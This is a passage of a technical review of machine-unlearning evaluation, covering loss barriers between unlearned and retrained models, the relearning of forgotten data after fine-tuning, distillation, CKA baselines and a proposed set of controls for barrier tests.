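| 1B | 18.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3B | 9.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8B | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Barriers shrink as the forget set or the model grows. For the 1B model, the mean barrier falls from about a quarter of the maximum to about a tenth, which suggests the bumps also get narrower. The largest barriers cannot be typical of all methods, because the appendix describes the TOFU paths for gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO as almost perfectly smooth.

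Cheng and Amiri note that the smoothness of the paths "comes at the cost of bad unlearning quality". The formula for the maximum barrier alone could produce this pattern, because it measures from the worse endpoint. If a forgetting score runs from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, the barrier can reach 70 when the worse endpoint is at 30, but can't exceed 2 when it is at 98. Models that have hardly unlearned anything may also have stayed so close to the original that the path between them is flat. A barrier of 0.0 for the largest model and forget set is therefore not evidence that the data are gone.

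#### Why a mixture of two unlearned models can remember more

When there is a forget-set barrier between two unlearned models, some mixture does better on the forgotten material than either of them. Suppose that both started from original weights w and that unlearning changed them by u₁ and u₂. The midpoint is

w + ½(u₁ + u₂).

If the two unlearned models are equally far from the original and in perpendicular directions, their midpoint is only about 71% as far from the original as either model. Forgetting was concentrated in particular regions along the line from the original to an unlearned model, so moving 29% closer to the original might undo much of it.

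A barrier that arises this way would be evidence of residual knowledge. The calculation uses only the two unlearned models, so specific facts that return at the midpoint must have been recoverable from their weights. But it doesn't help interpret a barrier on the line between an unlearned model and a retrained one.

#### Changing the order of examples or the optimiser

Cheng and Amiri also varied how they carried out unlearning while keeping the method the same. In curriculum learning, the model receives the training examples in a planned order, such as easy to hard. First-order training uses only the slope of the loss to choose each step, while second-order training also uses its curvature. The maximum barrier between two models was large when only one of them used a curriculum or only one used second-order training, but not when both used a curriculum or both used second-order training.

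These pairs had the same original model, forget set and loss function, so a difference in training procedure was enough to create a barrier. An unlearned model and a retrained one nearly always differ in procedure, often by more than these pairs did. That difference could therefore explain a barrier between them, although the forgotten data might also contribute.

In discussing these experiments, the 2025 version of the paper emphasises that models trained with fundamentally different optimisation techniques can end up in the same low-loss region, while the 2026 version emphasises that they can end up in different basins. Both could be true for different methods and datasets. In the classification experiments, models unlearned by gradient ascent with and without a curriculum were connected by smooth linear paths, whereas those unlearned by random labelling and SalUn needed curved paths.

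#### Smooth lines do not form consistent groups

The comparisons between methods give reason to doubt that a smooth line means a shared mechanism. On MUSE, forget-set scores changed smoothly along the line between the gradient ascent model and each other method's model, and Cheng and Amiri infer that all the methods handle forgotten data in similar ways. But they also report that NPO and SimNPO differ from each other on forgotten knowledge, and that both differ considerably from GradDiff.

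These conclusions are incompatible if similar networks are those that share the same set of invariances, as Lubana and colleagues define them. Under that definition, if gradient ascent is similar to both NPO and SimNPO, then NPO and SimNPO must be similar to each other. So for at least one pair of models, the smoothness of the line between them does not correctly indicate whether they are similar.

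Gradient ascent does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities, and Cheng and Amiri found that it differed significantly from the other methods on the retain set. A badly damaged model cannot recite text or answer questions, so its forgetting scores are close to zero. Forgetting scores could therefore change smoothly across mixtures of that model and a competent unlearned one, from low to even lower, even if the two models work in entirely different ways.

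Results from the 2025 version support the same conclusion. On TOFU, random labelling and GradDiff looked similar with a 5% forget set and dissimilar again with a 10% set, though neither algorithm had changed. Paths between SalUn models were often rough, even though Cheng and Amiri consider SalUn generally effective, so a rough path is a poor guide to how well a method works.

The choice of forget set also affects the barriers. Cheng and Amiri compared sets that earlier research had classified as hard or easy to unlearn, and found a maximum barrier of 18.5 for the hard set and 10.3 for the easy one. They suggest using smoothness as a measure of difficulty. However, the default set's barrier was 18.1, almost as high as the hard set's, so the maximum barrier identifies easy sets much better than hard ones.

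### Scores that disagree along one path

A path can look smooth on one score but not on another. As noted earlier, when Cheng and Amiri used RMU on MUSE's news articles, privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100 while other scores hardly changed. The privacy-leakage score measures how well an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data, relative to the same attack on a retrained model. Zero is ideal, and a large score in either direction indicates a mismatch with the retrained model.

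If the score changes continuously, some model on the curve must score zero and match the retrained model on this test, even though others on the curve are far from matching it. Being in the same basin as a retrained model therefore would not guarantee the same protection against privacy attacks. Another concern is that the curve for one score may be rough even when the curves for all the others are smooth.

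For Bad Teaching on the drug-interaction task, accuracy on the forget set was stable along the path, while accuracy on the retain set and on fresh examples fluctuated substantially. Cheng and Amiri present this as variation within one basin. Under their retain-set condition, however, a large fall in retain-set performance would count as a barrier, so it is unclear why these models belong to the same basin.

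### NPO and the return of hazardous knowledge

On TOFU, the linear path between the NPO-unlearned model and the retrained model was smooth, but NPO's forgetting was fragile on WMDP. Cheng and Amiri used NPO to remove knowledge about cyberattacks from a language model, and the forgetting quickly deteriorated when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. That text is unlikely to have retaught the model what it had lost, so much of the knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

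The two results suggest, but don't prove, that an unlearned model can retain knowledge even when there is no loss barrier on the straight line between it and a retrained model. The TOFU models learned a small number of invented facts during fine-tuning, whereas the WMDP model learned its knowledge throughout pretraining, which may make it harder to remove. WMDP also has no retrained model, so nobody can check whether there would be a barrier between that model and the one unlearned with NPO, or how much a model that never had the knowledge would have gained from the same Wikipedia text.

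Cheng and Amiri took three evenly spaced models from a path between two unlearned models and averaged their weights with those of the endpoints. On a straight path, this average is the midpoint. For NPO on WMDP, averaging reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 24.1% to 21.5% and made the forgetting much more resistant to the Wikipedia fine-tuning. Cheng and Amiri attribute this resistance to a smoother loss landscape around the averaged weights.

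The averaged model's lower accuracy is not clearly an improvement. WMDP's questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. NPO alone already scored at that level, and a lower score can mean that the model avoids correct answers, which requires some knowledge of them. The averaged model's greater resistance to fine-tuning is a better reason to prefer it, although this resistance does not bring it closer to a retrained model.

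## Barriers to the original model and the return of forgotten data

Cheng and Amiri did not independently measure residual knowledge in the models they compared with retraining, so their curves cannot show whether barriers correlate with it. Siddiqui and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning unlearned image classifiers and recording how much of the forgotten data came back. They also tested for barriers with the same methods. Their lines start at the original model, so a barrier is supposed to be a good sign here.

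### Fine-tuning as a measure of residual knowledge

In the main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane images. They trained a second model, the retrained model, from the same random initial weights on the other 49,500 images, the retain set. They also applied twelve unlearning methods to the original model, for 100 epochs each. They then fine-tuned every network, including the retrained one, on the retain set for ten epochs. In some runs they added 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. They measured accuracy only on forgotten images left out of fine-tuning.

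Residual knowledge then shows up as a difference between two accuracies on those images:

excess recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning − accuracy of the retrained model after the same fine-tuning.

The second term is necessary because fine-tuning can teach a network something new as well as restore what it had forgotten. A network that sees 100 unusual images of aeroplanes may get better at recognising other unusual aeroplanes, and the retrained model's accuracy did rise slightly as it saw more of them. It did not rise when the forget set held unusual images from all ten classes, since seeing one unusual image does little to help a network recognise another. The formula also compares final accuracies rather than gains, because an unlearning method that did nothing would leave forget accuracy near 100%. Fine-tuning could then add almost nothing, and the small gain would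 look like resistance to relearning.

The test works only with atypical images, because a retrained network gets nearly all the typical aeroplanes right anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the aeroplanes with the lowest published scores for how reliably networks classify an image they have not trained on. The original model got essentially all of these right, and the retrained model got fewer than half. The earlier formula therefore gives these images an average memorisation score of roughly 0.5 or more.

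### The forgotten aeroplanes return

SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling all seemed to work at first. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's outputs, and Circuit Breakers does the same with internal representations. All three methods lowered forget accuracy to about 50%, close to the retrained model's. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the retrained model just below 50%, and the fine-tuning data included none of the forgotten images, so the recovered information must have been in the unlearned models' weights.

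Fine-tuning raised the unlearned networks' accuracy on the 500 forgotten aeroplanes far above the retrained model's. Unlearning might have only made the networks less likely to answer "aeroplane", and fine-tuning might have reversed that, but a network that retained nothing about the forget set should then only match the retrained model. Networks unlearned with the same methods also recovered to nearly 100% accuracy when the forget set was spread over all ten classes.

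Membership inference, a common test of a network's outputs, did not detect the problem. The attack uses a network's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data, and guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained one, so by this test SCRUB had succeeded. Random relabelling failed the test, with the attack right 94.8% of the time. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the attack and accept that a better one might have detected more.

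Fine-tuning the SCRUB model on test images, which it had never seen, brought back less than fine-tuning on the retain set. A rough calculation suggests why. Let w₀ be the original weights and u the change that unlearning made to them. If w₀ is close to a minimum of the retain loss and H is the Hessian there, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the change by I − ηH. After k steps,

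remaining change = (I − ηH)ᵏ u.

If each step removes 0.1% of the change in some direction, less than 2% of it is left after 4,000 steps, but the change stays in directions where the retain loss is flat. Fine-tuning on the retain set therefore undoes whatever part of the unlearning affected performance on the retained data, and that part is large if the network uses the same weights for ordinary and odd aeroplanes. The loss on the test images has a different minimum, so it pulls the weights less directly towards w₀. The calculation holds only near the original weights, and a network that has moved far enough may settle somewhere else. This explanation fits the results below, but nobody has tested it on these networks.

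### Barriers on the line from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues interpolated from the original model to several of the other models. They describe loss barriers but plot accuracy, so a barrier appears as a dip. The relevant curves are those for the retain and test sets, because forget accuracy differs between the endpoints whether or not there is a barrier.

A high barrier separated the original model from the retrained one, although both started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original and the SCRUB model. L1 Sparse and Catastrophic Forgetting both fine-tune on the retain set while penalising large weights. They produced barriers according to the paper's text, though the published plots omit them, and they resisted relearning better than SCRUB. At first sight, a barrier therefore seems to show that a network has properly moved away from its original weights.

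However, the barrier to the retrained model probably has little to do with the forget set. Frankle and colleagues found barriers between copies of larger classifiers that also shared only their starting weights, even though the copies trained on identical data. A similar barrier would very likely separate the original from a second network trained on all 50,000 images, which would remember all 500 aeroplanes. Mixing the batch-normalisation statistics instead of recomputing them also tends to deepen the dips.

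A barrier to the original model also does not mean that the data are gone. After 100 epochs of Catastrophic Forgetting, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes was 42%, and fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 66%. That is much lower than the accuracy after SCRUB's near-complete recovery, but still well above the retrained model's.

None of these lines joins an unlearned model to the retrained one, although the paper introduces the analysis that way. A barrier between the SCRUB model and the retrained model is likely, because the SCRUB model is close to the original, which is itself separated from the retrained model. There is also no reason to expect a model to be connected to the retrained one if its unlearning method pushes the weights far away in some other direction. If these guesses are right, the test would find barriers both for models that relearn the forgotten data immediately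 and for models that resist relearning it.

### Creating distance and barriers on purpose

The existing methods that resisted relearning had also moved the weights further from the original model, so a barrier could be a side effect of distance. To separate the two, Siddiqui and colleagues designed some methods to create a barrier and others to increase the distance.

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Over 11 million weights, the noise alone amounts to a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.
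- Weight Dist Reg lowers the retain loss while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- CBFT, adapted from Lubana and colleagues, raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the unlearned model.

CBFT created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than the two distance methods. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that weight distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier does. The CBFT result is better evidence for this than the comparison of existing methods, in which distance and barriers rose together.

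The evidence is still limited, because each experiment was run only once, on the grounds that the differences were already large. CBFT did resist relearning strongly on CIFAR-100. It also helped substantially as a second stage after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. TAR, a method designed to make language models resist fine-tuning, added nothing in the same role. Building a barrier can therefore help, but less dependably than moving the weights.

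Distance from the original model cannot by itself make an unlearned network resist relearning. If the SCRUB model's hidden neurons were put in a random order, with their connections kept intact, the network would compute the same function. Fine-tuning would also bring back the forgotten aeroplanes at the same rate, because training treats all neurons alike. But the reordered network would be far from the original in weight space, very probably with a loss barrier between them, so it would pass both weight-space tests with all its residual knowledge intact. Among the methods tested, distance seems to predict resistance because of how the methods change the weights. Weight Distortion overwrites part of what the network has stored, and the network is then retrained on data that exclude the forget set. How much of the network is rebuilt in this way may matter more than how far its weights move.

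The results on other networks and datasets are less clear. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, forget accuracy after fine-tuning on the retain set was 93.4% for SCRUB, 78.9% for Weight Distortion, 73.9% for Weight Dist Reg and 63.5% for the retrained model. The order is the same as on CIFAR-10, but SCRUB was already at 85.7% before fine-tuning, so it had forgotten little. For ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, the paper's appendix describes Weight Dist Reg both as having become susceptible to relearning and as highly robust. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused its settings from the smaller network without retuning them.

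### The cost of resistance

The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest test accuracy. The table shows results for two of them on CIFAR-10 as the amount of unlearning increased. Each cell gives accuracy (%) before and after fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Test images | Forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 93.8 → 93.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
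| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 92.5 → 93.4 | 94.5 → 99.3 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 50 | 90.3 → 93.1 | 60.0 → 82.2 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 88.2 → 92.8 | 41.8 → 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 → 90.1 | 43.5 → 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 86.3 → 89.9 | 52.8 → 61.4 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 → 89.6 | 45.8 → 58.6 |

Nearly all of Weight Distortion's effect came in the first epoch, because the noise causes the forgetting and the fine-tuning only repairs the network. Catastrophic Forgetting needed the full 100 epochs. A 100-epoch unlearning run took about 2.5 hours, compared with about 3 hours to train the original model, so it saves little time over retraining.

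Even with Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to about 59% to 61%, while the retrained model stayed below 50%. Some of this gain must be general repair, since test accuracy rose too. But repair alone should not raise accuracy on these images above the retrained model's, so a little of the forget set's influence probably survived the noise.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to the nearest value on a coarser grid. Earlier work on language models had found that this rounding could restore unlearned knowledge by itself, without fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such effect in their image classifiers. Forget accuracy stayed where unlearning had left it until the weights were down to about 8 bits, when the networks stopped working.

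At that point forget accuracy jumped to 100% for most of the networks, because the broken networks labelled every image as an aeroplane and the forget set contained only aeroplanes. The jump is not evidence that the networks had recovered the forgotten data.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from model size. A language model has so many weights that unlearning may change each one only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.503 to 0.501 and the grid has steps of 0.01, both values round to 0.50 and the change disappears. This remains a hypothesis. When an image classifier's unlearning survives quantisation, that is no evidence that it will survive fine-tuning, since the SCRUB model's unlearning survived quantisation but not fine-tuning.

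### Relearning in language models

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that language models can also relearn forgotten data when the fine-tuning data do not contain the answers being tested, which they call benign relearning. In one experiment they used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned the model on questions about the same authors, leaving out every mention of one chosen book per author. When the unlearning had been light, the model produced the keywords missing from the fine-tuning data in more than 70% of cases.

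Hu and colleagues' main results include no retrained model for comparison, but one is hardly necessary for this experiment. A model that had not been trained on text about an invented author would have almost no chance of producing the title *Le Petit Sultan*. If the title was not in the fine-tuning data, it must have come from the unlearned weights.

A control is needed even more on WMDP, where Hu and colleagues had a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent reduced this to 1.27, and fine-tuning on general, publicly available background material raised it to 6.2. This is slightly above the original score, so the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, even if only to give more forthcoming answers. Without a comparison model that never had the hazardous knowledge, one can't say how much of the gain was recovery.

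Their results fit the weight-distance account only loosely. On TOFU, recovery became harder as unlearning took the model further from the original, but they measured this in unlearning steps, not weight distance, and more steps also damage the model more. They also conclude that unlearning is easier to reverse when it is done with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The scores don't clearly support this. After gradient ascent, fine-tuning brought the LoRA model back to 5.2 and the model unlearned by updating all its weights back to 6.2.

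#### Why related text brings knowledge back

In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Fine-tuning it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" made "Mark" likely again, though "Mark" was not in the fine-tuning text. This suggests that the pair could return because unlearning had made each name improbable without breaking the association between them.

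The stronger that association had been, the more often it returned. After the longest fine-tuning, the pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times per list, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The fine-tuning text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in the same name did so in only 9%, no better than gibberish. Lists of English women's names restored it in 20%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that shared topics drive the effect and attributes more of it to shared sentence structure.

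### When resistance is misleading

If recovery depends this much on the fine-tuning data, a model that resists one relearning test may fail another. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a language model edited to suppress a memorised secret. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on background text from the same domain did not bring the secret back, but training on the secret itself did so within three steps, whichever part of the network had been edited. Training on the secret can also teach it anew, so fast recovery alone is weak evidence that the model had retained it. However, a simple classifier reading the edited model's internal activations could still detect the secret perfectly.

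*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same weakness on TOFU. Some models looked robust when fine-tuned only on retain data but recovered most of the forgotten content when forget examples were included. If forgotten content returns after fine-tuning on retain data alone, as it did with the aeroplanes, that is therefore strong evidence of residual knowledge, but if it doesn't return, that is only weak evidence that nothing remains.

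A model can also fail to relearn because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested eleven unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model on WMDP. Versions whose internal changes were concentrated on the forgotten material regained a lot of accuracy, about 27 percentage points after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Versions that had collapsed on ordinary text regained little, as did versions that unlearning had barely changed, because these had little to regain. Interpreting a small gain therefore requires knowing the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and its performance on retained material.

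Comparing with a retrained model helps catch this. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators, counting how often each one produced the forgotten kind of image after 50 steps of relearning. Every unlearned model produced fewer such images than the retrained model on handwritten digits, and more on photographs of faces. If the goal is to match the retrained model, producing fewer is not an improvement, because a network that is harder to teach than one that never saw the data has been altered in some other way.

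Some evidence from language models links greater weight distance to changes that are harder to reverse. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that its method changed the weights much more than NPO and another preference-based method did, and was significantly harder to reverse. But the comparison covers only three methods, which differ in more than distance.

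The shape of the loss surface is also an unreliable guide to whether forgotten data will return. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights surrounded by low loss, which is meant to limit the effect of later fine-tuning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) combined SAM with NPO, but the model's score on forgotten facts still rose from 15% to 58% after relearning on unrelated questions. A different method from the same paper resisted relearning much better. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on two of five forgotten topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

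### Identical outputs from different starting weights

An experiment with distillation gives the clearest demonstration that residual knowledge can be invisible in a model's outputs. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. Korean was the material to forget, so the second model serves as the retrained model, though it lacks a whole capability and not just a few examples.

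They then trained two students to imitate the retrained model on both languages. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the retrained model almost exactly, so the first student was a perfectly unlearned model when judged by its outputs.

When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three networks on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started from the original weights relearned it much faster than the retrained model. The student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same rate as the retrained model. The result was the same when the networks were meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since the two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference must come from what the first student inherited in its weights.

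Lee and colleagues did not measure barriers, but their three networks would be a good test of the method. The student that started from random weights has no residual knowledge, but a large barrier would probably still separate it from the retrained model, as is usual for networks with different random starting weights. A barrier would probably separate the student with the original weights from the retrained model too. If so, a barrier to the retrained model would not distinguish the student that kept its knowledge of Korean from the one that never had any.

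#### Damaging and rebuilding an unlearned model

In practice there is no retrained model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues unlearned the original model by standard methods and distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The new network relearned far more slowly than its teacher, the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained one. The benefit depended on the quality of the teacher. On arithmetic, distillation helped less after RMU, which had left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for a better method.

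Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distilling it back into shape. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

which is a straight line from the unlearned model towards noise, with α setting how far along it to go. Larger values of α gave slower relearning and required more distillation. On the language task the trade-off was roughly linear, and at the strongest settings the result matched the retrained model's resistance for 60% to 80% of the computation.

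The amount of noise, β, mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could work as well. In that case the damaged model's distance from the unlearned one equals α times the size of the weights, so distance and resistance rise together, as they did for the image classifiers. But the amount of rebuilding also rises with α, so the experiment fits both explanations and does not show that barriers play a special role.

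The method did less well on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed relearning but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by nearly 5 percentage points, and the overall trade-off was about the same as for other robust methods. Distillation could not repair heavier damage. The undamaged model scored 55% on MMLU, while accuracy after distillation was 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25%, the same as guessing, at α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute this to undertraining, since they could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to train the model originally.

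## Repeated retraining and the controls a barrier test needs

The published loss-barrier comparisons of unlearned and retrained models lack a retrain-to-retrain baseline. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) built one for comparing networks' internal activations, without interpolating weights. They retrained ten models and checked whether unlearned models differ from these by more than the ten differ from one another.

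### Comparing activations across ten retrained models

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 has to unlearn all 5,000 aeroplane training images in CIFAR-10. Retraining uses only the other nine classes, so the retrained models never predict "aeroplane" and score 0% on the forget set.

For each image, Yong and colleagues record the activations in the layer just before the output. With n images, these fill the n rows of a matrix X for one network and Y for another, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

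CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ⟨M, N⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the products, and ‖M‖ is the square root of ⟨M, M⟩. The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j measures how similar the first network's activations are for images i and j. CKA therefore compares two tables of similarities between images. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For networks with one neuron in that layer, it is the squared correlation between the two neurons.

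CKA has a practical advantage over a loss barrier because neuron order does not affect it. Reordering the neurons replaces X with XP, where P is a permutation matrix, and XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The two |x| networks, which differ only in neuron order, therefore have a CKA of 1.

Yong and colleagues compute CKA for pairs of retrained models to find its normal range. They then resample the ten models 10,000 times, rebuild the range each time, and record how often a tested model falls outside it. The result is "detected" if the model falls outside in at least 95% of resamples, "no signature" if it does so in at most 5%, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They resample models rather than pairs because pairs that share a model are not independent.

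A model outside the range is inconsistent with retraining on this measure, but a model inside it may still retain some of what it was meant to forget.

On the forget set, the range was 0.777 to 0.836. All seven unlearning methods scored outside this range. A retrained model that Yong and colleagues had held out of the baseline scored 0.800. The table shows some of the results. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. Amnesiac, like SCRUB, works on the network's outputs, and POUR-D works directly on its representations.

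| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Forget-set CKA with retrained models | Linear probe on forget set (%) | Epochs to relearn the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 0.580 | 98.2 | – |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.800 | 45.1 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0 | 0.517 | 46.0 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0 | 0.603 | 70.2 | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 0.630 | 70.2 | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 0.087 | 74.7 | not reached (0 of 3) |

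These CIFAR-10 networks all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, so the range may be narrower than it would be for networks trained from separate random weights. Yong and colleagues calibrated five other measures in the same way, and the held-out model was also inconclusive on one of them, with an outside rate of 18%. Leaving out each of the ten retrained models in turn would give a better estimate of the rule's false-alarm rate.

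### A difference from retraining is not a measure of memory

CKA does not rank these models by how much information about the forget set they retain. The original model, which was trained on the whole forget set, scores 0.580 for similarity to the retrained models, while the SCRUB model scores 0.517. By this measure, SCRUB moved the network away from the retrained models.

The linear probe measures something closer to residual knowledge. Yong and colleagues freeze a network, replace its final layer with a new one, and train that layer on all ten classes with the correct labels. If the probe then recognises aeroplanes, the frozen layers must represent them differently from other images. The probe recognised 45.1% of the aeroplanes in the retrained model and 46.0% in the SCRUB model. SCRUB's CKA is far outside the normal range, so it changed the network in some way that retraining would not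 have, but the probe found almost no extra information about aeroplanes.

For the relearning test, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on five of the forgotten images until they classified 90% of new aeroplanes correctly. SSD models reached this accuracy sooner than any retrained model and still classified 79% to 83% of the other test images correctly, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained models. This is the experiment's best evidence of residual knowledge. SCRUB models were much faster than SSD models, but their accuracy on all other classes fell to 0%, probably because they had started to call every image an aeroplane. None of the Amnesiac models relearned the class, although a probe could recover three quarters of the aeroplanes from them.

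Retrained models can also gain a lot from relearning. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports a procedure that raised a retrained model's accuracy on the missing class from 0% to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class.

### The order in which a model learned

Repeating the retraining helps only if the retrained models followed the right procedure. Language models usually learn in stages, such as general instructions and then mathematics, and a theorem about linear models shows how the order of these stages can affect unlearning.

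Consider a linear model with squared loss that trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, with a penalty in each stage on moving away from the previous weights. A second copy trains on B and then on A. Both copies then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget examples, whose inputs are the rows of a matrix X_U. If the copies' weights differ by Δ₀ at the start, then after t steps of size η they differ by

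Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U)ᵗ Δ₀.

Each step enlarges the difference between the two copies in every direction that the forget examples span and leaves it unchanged in the others. With one forget example of x = 1 and η = 0.05, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so a difference of 0.1 grows to about 1.08 after 25 steps.

By the theorem, the copies' predictions on test data eventually move apart exponentially. Each copy could have its own retrained reference, trained in the matching order, but the distance between those two references stays fixed, so at least one unlearned copy must eventually be far from its reference. Gradient ascent cannot correct this because it uses only the forget set, not information about how the model was trained.

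The proof assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, that no forget input is a combination of the others, and that the test data are varied enough to reveal differences in the directions the forget set spans. It does not cover methods that also train on the retain set. The theorem describes what happens after many steps, and gradient ascent on a squared loss eventually ruins a model anyway. The theorem alone therefore gives little reason for concern when the ascent is stopped early.

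Experiments suggest that stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, which differed only in when the refusals came, and then unlearned the refusals by gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The versions diverged within a few steps, even when two started with nearly identical predictions. In the largest cases, the damage to mathematics scores differed by more than 20% between orders. In all but one combination of model and method, the model forgot the refusals most slowly when it had learned them last.

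In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned two differently worded answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests, in all six possible orders. The researchers then unlearned one of the wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, the other wording also became less likely. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely.

A retrained reference should go through the same stages as the original, in the same order, with only the forget data missing. A reference that learned the retain data in one shuffled stage would differ from the original in both training data and training order, and either difference could cause a barrier. Matching the order removes that ambiguity but does not guarantee that the unlearning method can reach the reference.

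### A proposed set of controls

A barrier test could use the same approach as the CKA study, but it would need further controls to link a barrier to the forget set. The test proposed below is not an established standard.

1. Train several retrained models and measure the retrain-to-retrain baseline over every pair.
2. Align the neurons in every pair with the same algorithm and the same amount of searching, and recompute the batch-normalisation statistics. Report the barriers before and after alignment.
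3. Draw separate curves for the retain set and the forget set. Under the sign convention of Cheng and Amiri, the two kinds of barrier could cancel out in a combined curve.
4. Apply the unlearning method to a model that never saw the forget set. This is the sham control.
5. Include a model that is known to have residual knowledge, as a positive control.
6. Run the same relearning test on the unlearned, retrained, sham and positive-control models.

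#### The sham control

The sham control applies the unlearning method to a model that never learned the forget set. This measures how large a barrier the method creates by itself, which the retrain-to-retrain baseline cannot do. If gradient ascent on the forget set produces the same barrier in this model, the barrier comes from gradient ascent rather than residual knowledge.

It is hard to decide how much sham unlearning to apply. A model that never saw the forget set often has a high forget loss already. If the method stops when forget accuracy falls below some level, it may stop immediately, and the sham control will hardly differ from an ordinary retrained model. If it runs for a fixed number of steps, it may push the forget loss much higher than in the real unlearned model. Comparing two sham controls, one that takes as many steps as the real unlearning run and one that moves as far in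 weight space, would show whether the choice matters.

The closest existing example is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then applied Circuit Breakers, which disrupts internal representations, to models of both kinds. They wanted to combine filtering and Circuit Breakers as defences, but a filtered model with Circuit Breakers is also close to a sham control. They suggest using their models to study unlearning.

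The match is imperfect because the filter was deliberately broad. The strong version removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, including harmless ones that contained the listed terms. A barrier between filtered and unfiltered models could come from any of that missing text.

#### The positive control

If a model with known residual knowledge produces no unusual barrier, the test cannot detect that kind of knowledge, and a low barrier for the unlearned model is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. The original model is the simplest positive control, but it is too easy a case because the knowledge is already evident in its outputs.

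A harder control is the student that Lee and colleagues distilled from the original weights. Its outputs were like the retrained model's, but it kept residual knowledge of Korean. A barrier test that cannot distinguish this student from retrained models adds little to a test of outputs.

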